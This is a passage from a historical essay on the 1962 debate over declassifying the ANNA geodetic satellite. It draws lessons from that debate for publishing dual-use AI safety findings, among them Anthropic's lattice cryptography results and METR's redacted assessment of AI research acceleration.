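The word "some" matters because Brown had just told the subcommittee that Vanguard and Transit gave less accurate answers than a satellite designed for geodesy would. A rival tracking ANNA without American help would not have known when the lamp was due to flash. But the satellite was also designed to transmit continuously on four radio frequencies, and anyone with suitable receivers could have measured the Doppler shift. The United States could have kept the flash timetable and its own observations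 secret, but it could not have stopped others from using the satellite.

Brown's strongest argument was that geodesy did not limit the accuracy of the missiles that the United States had or was "thinking about". The usual method of combining errors supports him. For the Soviet missile that American analysts forecast for 1963, cutting the geodetic error from 1,000 feet to 100 feet would have reduced the expected miss of 3,700 metres by about 12 metres.

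He was less convincing when he separated geodesy from mapping. He pointed out that a geodetic grid does not show where a city or a river is, so somebody still has to make the map. That argument had some force for American targeting of Siberia, but a Soviet planner could already buy Western maps. The planner might still have lacked an accurate tie between the North American datum and the launch site, and ANNA was designed to provide ties of this kind.

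### Casey's objection

Representative Bob Casey of Texas noticed that Brown's case depended on the missiles of the day. He asked whether a future weapon with limited power and high accuracy, meant for something short of "an all-out wipe-out operation", would not need better data than anyone then had. Brown agreed that it was one possibility. He said the department had considered the problem carefully, but that he could not discuss it further in open session.

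Casey asked whether ANNA would supply the better data, and Brown conceded that it would improve geodetic accuracy. Casey suggested that perhaps some of the results should therefore be secret. Brown answered, "No, sir, I do not," and again offered to explain in private.

Brown's only substantive public reply was that as needs grew, "refinements of unclassified programs can probably take care of it". This addresses American missiles but not Casey's worry about Soviet ones. If anything, it strengthens the objection, because anything that an unclassified programme supplies to one side is available to the other.

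Casey was right about timing, because missiles go on improving after a gravity term is published. The same reduction in geodetic error, from 1,000 feet to 100, that improved accuracy by 12 metres for the missile forecast for 1963 would have improved it by about 170 metres for a missile with a CEP of 185 metres, which the best Minuteman III had reached by 1983. Brown's test did not specify how far ahead to look, so a result could pass when it was released and fail twenty years later, when it was too late to withdraw it.

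Casey reminded the subcommittee of "one great scientific breakthrough" that had been in all the public libraries when the government wanted to use it, so officials had to go around collecting it. He did not name it, but he was probably thinking of nuclear fission, which physicists had described in open journals in 1939. He then asked for a detailed, classified explanation of why ANNA should be unclassified. Brown agreed, and Karth told his staff to arrange a closed session.

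The public argument therefore does not answer the best objection to it. Brown may have had a good answer, such as knowledge of how far Soviet geodesists had got by themselves. Readers of the open record had to trust that he had one, much as NASA's scientists had taken the opposite conclusion on trust in 1960.

### What secrecy cost the scientists

Brown's test concerned only what an enemy would gain, but the three scientific leaders who testified after him talked mostly about what the United States lost through secrecy.

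Newell appeared the next day and said that, as a scientist, he felt strongly that declassification was right. He attributed the change partly to the National Academy of Sciences, whose members had been very unhappy about the secrecy and had repeatedly raised it, including with Jerome Wiesner, the president's science adviser. Their pressure may have prompted the fresh look at the evidence that Brown described. Newell thought openness would make the satellite more useful and improve the country's image abroad. He did not want to take ANNA away from the Defense Department, but he wanted the department and NASA to plan a continuing programme together, with NASA responsible for the scientific side.

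With the Defense Department's approval, NASA had already made two promises to foreign scientists at the April meeting in Washington of the international Committee on Space Research. It would announce the flash times in advance and, eventually, schedule flashes for selected foreign observatories. To qualify, an observatory had to measure directions to 2 seconds of arc, give its telescope's coordinates on its country's main datum, and supply its results for publication within six months of each flash. In return, the Americans would get observations and exact positions from countries that had often kept such positions secret. John Nicolaides, who had organised ANNA for the Navy before moving to NASA, told the House Committee on Science and Astronautics that for a very small amount of money the United States would have some of the world's best scientists working on the problem.

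Admiral Arnold Karo's agency, the Coast and Geodetic Survey, had opposed the classification but cooperated with ANNA anyway. Karo argued that geodesy of the whole world needs everyone's help, and that as a civilian scientist he could not see what there was to protect, because positions around the world were already known well enough for normal purposes. He added that the military side was not his to judge. The Ohio State geodesists had made the first of these arguments to the Air Force ten years earlier.

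Karth asked whether the secrecy had also restricted the satellite's design, for example by limiting its height or ruling out certain experiments. Karo said he had meant only that secrecy limited how many people could contribute ideas and observations.

Whipple spoke on the last day. Karth said Whipple was more responsible for the declassification than anyone else he could think of, because his evidence to the full committee earlier that year had prompted the hearings. Whipple congratulated the Defense Department on its "sound judgment" and predicted that at least 15 or 20 countries would take part if they could rely on real cooperation. But he complained of at least six years of "indecision and incoherent leadership". He blamed the project's transfers from one agency to another rather than the people involved, and said that each such change wastes planning, particularly where other countries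 are involved.

The witnesses disagreed about whether secrecy had caused delays. The physicist James Van Allen had called the slow progress on a geodetic satellite almost a national dereliction. Macomber said that classification had not slowed the building of the satellite, and Nicolaides, who knew both agencies' programmes, thought the country had lost no time. Both men had helped to run ANNA and had reason to defend its record, but they also knew the hardware best. They were judging only the satellite's construction, and Nicolaides himself said that classification had limited what the project could achieve by shutting out scientists without clearances. Nobody could say when NASA's cancelled satellite would have flown.

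By May 1962 a lack of money was a more immediate threat than secrecy. Macomber wanted six successful satellites in different orbits, at a cost of up to $70 million, but the Defense Department had authorised only two launches, and one had just failed. Whipple pointed out that declassifying ANNA did not create a programme to follow it.

### The argument after 1962

NASA and the Defense and Commerce Departments began a follow-on programme, the National Geodetic Satellite Program, in 1964. Its first satellite, GEOS 1, went up in November 1965 with a flashing lamp, a SECOR transponder and Doppler transmitters like ANNA's, plus reflectors for laser beams. Karo's agency also got its wish, and from 1966 its cameras photographed PAGEOS, a large balloon satellite, from stations around the world. The armed services kept satellites of their own, including the Army's SECOR series and the Navy's Transit,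 but military instruments also flew on the civilian satellites.

Casey turned out to be right about missiles. Newell writes in *Deepening Perspective* that even in the 1960s the armed services wanted more accurate geodesy, mainly to determine the finer terms of the gravity field, which affected long-range missiles as well as navigation and photographic satellites. Brown's statement that geodesy was not the limiting factor was true of the weapons of 1962 but not of later ones.

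This does not mean that ANNA should have remained secret. Brown's argument that anyone can learn from anyone's satellite sounded like his weakest, but it held up better than his strongest. The cameras used for the Smithsonian's open gravity model of 1966 could photograph any sufficiently bright sunlit satellite, regardless of its owner or classification. To keep such a model from Soviet planners, the government would have had to classify the Smithsonian's work as well, and then persuade astronomers in England, France and Czechoslovakia to stop publishing. From 1968 the Soviet Union was also launching its own geodetic satellites.

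The Defense Department's later practice was a compromise between the two men's positions. It released the broad features of its gravity models but kept the fine ones secret until late 1993. Harmonics of higher degree describe finer detail, since the width of a single high or low is roughly 20,000 kilometres divided by the degree.

| Model | Highest degree published in full | Width of the smallest features |
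|---|---|---|
| Smithsonian, 1966 | 8 | 2,500 km |
| WGS 72 | 12 | 1,700 km |
| WGS 84, before late 1993 | 41 | 490 km |
| WGS 84, complete | 180 | 110 km |

The line between open and secret terms moved as the science advanced. It would also move under Brown's test, since a term is no longer worth hiding once others have published it. By that standard, the department was slow. Richard Rapp of Ohio State University published a gravity model complete to degree 180 in 1981, a dozen years before the department released its terms above degree 41. Any advantage that secrecy still protected must have come from more accurate values, perhaps in regions where the military had gravity readings that Rapp lacked.

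## What the case implies for publishing AI safety findings with other uses

AI companies now have to decide how much AI safety research to publish, a choice like the Defense Department's over its gravity terms. AI safety research is the study of how to keep AI systems from causing harm through accidents, misuse or unintended behaviour.

### When an AI safety finding is dual-use

A dual-use AI safety finding is a result of AI safety research that people could also use to make AI systems more capable or to do harm. The researcher's purpose does not determine whether a finding is dual-use, and the same was true of measurements of the Earth's flattening.

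Some findings mainly make systems safer. A reliable way to check how much computing power a company used to train a model would help inspectors enforce a treaty, but it probably would not improve anyone's models. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) contrasts such work with research that has "capability externalities", meaning that it improves performance as well as safety. Its example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to give more of the answers people prefer. This makes the model better behaved and more useful.

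Other findings are easy to misuse. *Position: The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) warns that a government could use methods for controlling a model's behaviour to censor what the model tells people. The paper still opposes halting the research, because badly controlled models also hurt people and could do far more damage as they begin to act with less supervision. This is a good reason to continue the research, but it doesn't justify publishing every result.

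### Four questions from the geodesy case

The history of satellite geodesy suggests four questions to ask before publishing a dual-use finding:

- Could the people who might misuse it find it out anyway?
- Does it remove the factor that now limits the harm they can do?
- Who has the other things needed to use it?
- Would secrecy lose contributions that openness brings?

For the satellite results of 1958 and 1959, all four answers supported publication. Anyone could track a satellite, as Emil Buchar had in Prague. The pear-shaped term would have made the missiles of the day only about a metre more accurate. Only a government with intercontinental missiles could use the numbers for targeting, and geodesists needed observations from many countries. The answer about the limiting factor changed as missiles improved, which was Representative Casey's objection in 1962.

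These questions, and the comparisons between geodesy and AI that follow, are one interpretation of the geodesy case. The questions are not an established test. Writers on AI have mostly drawn their comparisons from computer security, medicine and arms control.

The closest published counterpart is a framework for judging whether publishing a result helps attackers more than defenders, from Shevlane and Dafoe's *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020). They consider whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway and how much else attackers would need to apply it. Publication therefore helps attackers most when they are in a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to use a result but not to discover it. The Soviet Union of 1959 was mostly above that zone because it had its own satellites and analysts.

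Shevlane and Dafoe reject a common argument for publishing, that another researcher will soon publish the same thing. Every researcher in a field could use this excuse, so they want each one to ask what rule the whole field should follow. Each of the groups that published on the flattening in 1958 and 1959 could have used the excuse by pointing to the others. The better argument for publishing was that the Soviet Union could measure the flattening itself.

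Their framework also considers whether people can protect themselves once they know about a danger, a question that hardly arose in geodesy. Learning the Earth's true flattening did not help anyone defend a missile silo. In computer security, programmers can often fix a flaw within weeks and send the fix to every user over the internet, so disclosure tends to help defenders. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with a weakness in master-key locks that a researcher published in 2003. The only complete fix was to replace the whole system.

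Shevlane and Dafoe wrote after a dispute in 2019, when OpenAI delayed the release of its text generator GPT-2 because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news. Two master's students at Brown University built and released their own version to show that the delay was futile. Critics of OpenAI borrowed arguments from computer security, which Shevlane and Dafoe thought did not apply well to AI. They concluded that openness probably does less for security in AI than in software.

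### Anthropic's lattice results

In November 2026 the AI company Anthropic published results on lattice cryptography that one of its unreleased models had found. The results are about mathematics rather than AI, but they come from a kind of safety testing in which Anthropic measures how well its models can break codes before it releases them.

Encryption relies on mathematical problems that are too hard for an eavesdropper to solve. A large quantum computer could solve the problems behind much of today's encryption, so organisations have begun to switch to "post-quantum" methods. Several standards from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) use lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. These lattices have extra algebraic structure, which makes them efficient but may also help an attacker.

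Anthropic's main result is a quantum algorithm that attacks certain structured-lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time. For a problem of size n, its running time grows roughly like n to the power log n, rather than like 2ⁿ. Doubling n from 256 to 512 makes an attack that takes 2ⁿ steps 2²⁵⁶ times longer, but makes one that takes n to the power log₂ n steps only about 130,000 times longer.

Scott Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, concluded that two of the central problems in post-quantum cryptography no longer count as hard for quantum computers. That is a big change in theory for cryptographers, but he added that the algorithm was apparently too slow to be practical even on a large quantum computer.

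A panel of cryptographers then estimated, in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), that the attack needs vastly more computation against the NIST standards than earlier attacks, which were already far out of reach. Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, would be far too few to break the smallest versions. Stronger versions use more components of size 256 rather than larger components, so they avoid the kind of growth that would help the new attack most.

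NIST (2026) announced on 3 December that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards. NIST was judging its own work, but the panel's calculation supports its assessment.

The lattice attack in 2026 resembles the pear-shaped term in 1959, which was a real advance but made no practical difference to the missiles of its day because something else was the limiting factor. To use the lattice attack, an attacker would also need a large quantum computer, which nobody is known to have. Casey's objection applies here too, because CIRG expects others to improve the attack soon. An eavesdropper can also record encrypted messages now and wait for a better method, so attacks developed in the 2030s could expose some of today's secrets.

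The big difference from geodesy is that defenders can act on the result. The panel advised organisations to keep moving to post-quantum methods, choose the highest security level they can, and combine methods that rely on different mathematics. It also wanted engineers to be able to replace one method with another quickly, and asked NIST to standardise a wider range of designs. All of this would have been harder to justify if the attack had stayed secret.

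Publishing also gave other people evidence they would not otherwise have had. Anthropic reported finding no better attack on lattices without the extra structure, and some of its other results strengthened the theory behind them. The panel counted this as meaningful evidence that those systems are secure. It urged AI companies to publish what they had tried, which systems had resisted and how much effort they had put into each, because a failed attack is reassuring only if other people know how thorough it was.

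Anthropic gave the results to several of the panel's members on 16 November, two weeks before the panel's assessment appeared, instead of publishing everything at once. It had taken a similar approach to HAWK, a digital signature method, when it shared its attack with HAWK's designers that June and agreed with them on when to make it public.

Short delays like these are useful, but it is hard to prevent leaks during them. Charles Hoskinson, one of the people Anthropic had briefed on the lattice results, posted a hash of the main paper's title. A hash is a short code computed from a text, which lets someone prove later that they knew the text without revealing it now. Aaronson recounts that Michael DeBono used two AI models to guess plausible titles until one matched the hash. The title revealed what kind of attack existed and on which problems, though it did not contain the proof.

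### The weaknesses that two companies withheld

Within a week, though, Anthropic chose to withhold the details of other findings. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government and restricted access to the findings, and they would not publish their methods or exactly when they had made the discoveries. The weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice papers and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies did not consider them an immediate threat to the public.

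The lattice attack was too slow to be practical, and it concerned systems that organisations were only beginning to adopt. These weaknesses are in systems that people already use, and the replacements will take time to install. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. In Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), eight companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, supported the US government's call for everyone to move faster.

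This decision is harder because others may make the same discovery independently. Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses separately, although they did not say whether these were the same ones, and they pointed out that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research. In 1962 Harold Brown argued for openness from a similar observation, that anyone can learn from anyone's satellite, whereas the two companies concluded that defenders should hurry.

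Both conclusions make sense. If rivals will find something anyway, secrecy can only delay them. Delay would have been of little use with ANNA, because nobody could have used the time to change the shape of the Earth or move a city. In cryptography, defenders can use the delay to replace vulnerable systems. The argument for withholding the methods therefore weakens as they replace those systems, and it would also weaken if another group published first.

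The events of 2026 also cast doubt on Shevlane and Dafoe's earlier assumption that attackers were more likely to find a software flaw for themselves than to make a scientific discovery. When AI models can make mathematical discoveries, a company has less reason to expect to be the only one that knows about a discovery for long.

### METR's redacted assessment

In 2026, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. This is a safety question because AI that helps build its own successors could leave people too little time to check each new model. Anthropic gave METR internal data on training and computing power, test scores for unreleased models, and interviews with staff.

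METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI. But readers of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) cannot see most of the evidence that its researchers found most informative. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and used that right to withhold details "that could accelerate other AI developers".

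This is a clear example of a dual-use AI safety finding, because evidence of how fast a company is progressing may also show rivals how it is making that progress. The arrangement resembles the 1960 agreement under which NASA would have published conclusions from ANNA without the tracking data. METR's terms were fairer to readers because METR could say that Anthropic had removed something and whether a conclusion depended on it. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Foreign scientists who sent gravity readings to Ohio State were not told what the contract's wording left out.

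The four questions are harder to answer for METR's evidence than for the lattice attack. Nobody outside Anthropic can observe its training runs the way Buchar observed Sputnik 2. Competitors might discover the same techniques through their own experiments, but outsiders cannot judge how soon without knowing what the techniques are.

Using the evidence also requires large numbers of chips and skilled researchers, and only a few developers have enough of both. The small number of possible users was reassuring in geodesy, but here those few developers are the ones Anthropic wanted to keep from speeding up, so their small number does not make publication safer. Whether the missing details would speed them up depends on whether their progress is limited by ideas or by computing power. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic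 also redacted METR's analysis of bottlenecks (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems).

Secrecy in this case excluded outside experts who could have helped interpret the evidence. METR reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. The interpretation also matters for Anthropic's own safety rules. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Without the redacted evidence, the public has to take each organisation's judgement largely on trust.

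Anthropic also has a commercial reason to hide information that would help its competitors, much as American oil companies did with their gravity readings. Its stated reason may be sincere, but readers can't tell from the redactions which motive mattered more.

Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepted them in exchange for METR's access. He wants Congress to demand the full report. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes a more general solution with several levels of disclosure. At one level, approved outsiders could examine sensitive material and try to reproduce the result. The paper compares AI companies to drug companies, which publish their trial plans and data on side effects but not how they make their drugs.

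The drug comparison only partly fits METR's evidence. A trial can show that a drug works without revealing how to manufacture it, but a record of which changes made a model better may both prove the improvement and show others how to reproduce it. Letting more reviewers see such a record in confidence would still help, because METR's reading of the evidence would be easier to trust if a second group with the same access had reached it independently.

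### Sharing safety research with rivals

Bucknall and colleagues consider the harder case of research that hostile or competing countries do together. They identify four risks. The work might make AI more capable everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose other national secrets, or give a partner an opportunity for sabotage. They then compare four areas of research.

| Area | What countries would work on | Main difficulty | Suitability |
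|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Ways to check claims about models and data centres | Inspectors may learn about hardware and security | Easier |
| Protocols | Written standards and best practices | Countries may shape standards to suit themselves | Easier |
| Infrastructure | Shared computers and software for safety research | People can use the same resources for other purposes | Harder |
| Evaluations | Tests of what models can do | Tests related to weapons may involve national secrets | Harder |

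Two precedents come from arms control. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, which prevent unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. The devices were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. Under the Open Skies Treaty, countries let one another fly over their territory with approved sensors of limited resolution. The Defense Department's split between broad and fine gravity terms followed a similar principle.

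The United States also had a reason to share permissive action links that it did not have for geodesy. An accidental Soviet launch would have endangered Americans, so the United States gained when Soviet weapons became safer, but not when Soviet missiles became more accurate. If a dangerous AI system in one country could harm people in others, each country has a similar interest in its rivals' safety. This is a stronger reason for sharing than any Brown could offer for ANNA, but it applies only to the part of a finding that makes systems safer.

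*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) came from a conference of more than 100 participants from 11 countries. It lists verification, risk management standards and risk evaluations as areas where competitors can benefit from working together. Bucknall and colleagues are more cautious about cooperating on evaluations, and METR's experience supports them, since an evaluation produced the evidence Anthropic most wanted to hide. Both positions can hold if rivals share general testing methods and keep sensitive results to themselves.

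Cooperation has continued since then. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has contributors from the Shanghai AI Lab, the EU's AI Office, an Indian ministry, and the British, Japanese and Korean government institutes for AI safety or security. In Bucknall and colleagues' terms, an agreed list of priorities is "coordination", the pursuit of common goals in parallel, and does not commit anyone to "collaboration", in which the parties work together. American and Chinese researchers already collaborate on individual papers, and since 2017 American work on AI safety has had more co-authors from China than from any other foreign country.

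*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) argues that joint research between competing AI companies is most productive when each contributes something the others lack, and that it gives each a stake in the others' safety. Gravity readings, similarly, became more useful to all geodesists once they covered the whole Earth. But companies that compare safety results may have to reveal much more about their methods than geodesists did, since a gravity reading from Finland did not usually reveal how the Finns had built their gravimeter.

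### Where the comparison fails

The Earth's flattening was the same for every country, and no government could change it after someone published it. Many AI findings are about one model or one way of training models, so a weakness may disappear in the next version. Cryptography falls between these cases because the mathematical weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found have always existed, but people can stop using the systems that contain them.

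In 1959, few states had missiles, and building one took years of work and huge factories. Some software findings can be used by one person with an ordinary computer, so far more people could misuse them than could use geodesy to target a missile then. Using the lattice attack or METR's evidence requires scarce equipment, which makes both closer to geodesy than many AI findings are.

Timing is just as important. Missiles took many years to become accurate enough for the pear-shaped term to matter, so Brown could reasonably start with the missiles that existed. But someone can use a software finding the day it appears, so a publisher may have no time to correct a mistake.

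Shevlane and Dafoe warn AI researchers against copying publication rules from any one field, and their warning applies to geodesy as much as to computer security. The early satellite results were unusually easy to release because all four answers happened to favour release. Historians also cannot check the decision against its worst possible outcome, because no country has fired an intercontinental missile in war. They can estimate, in metres, how publication affected missile accuracy, but not whether it led to any deaths.
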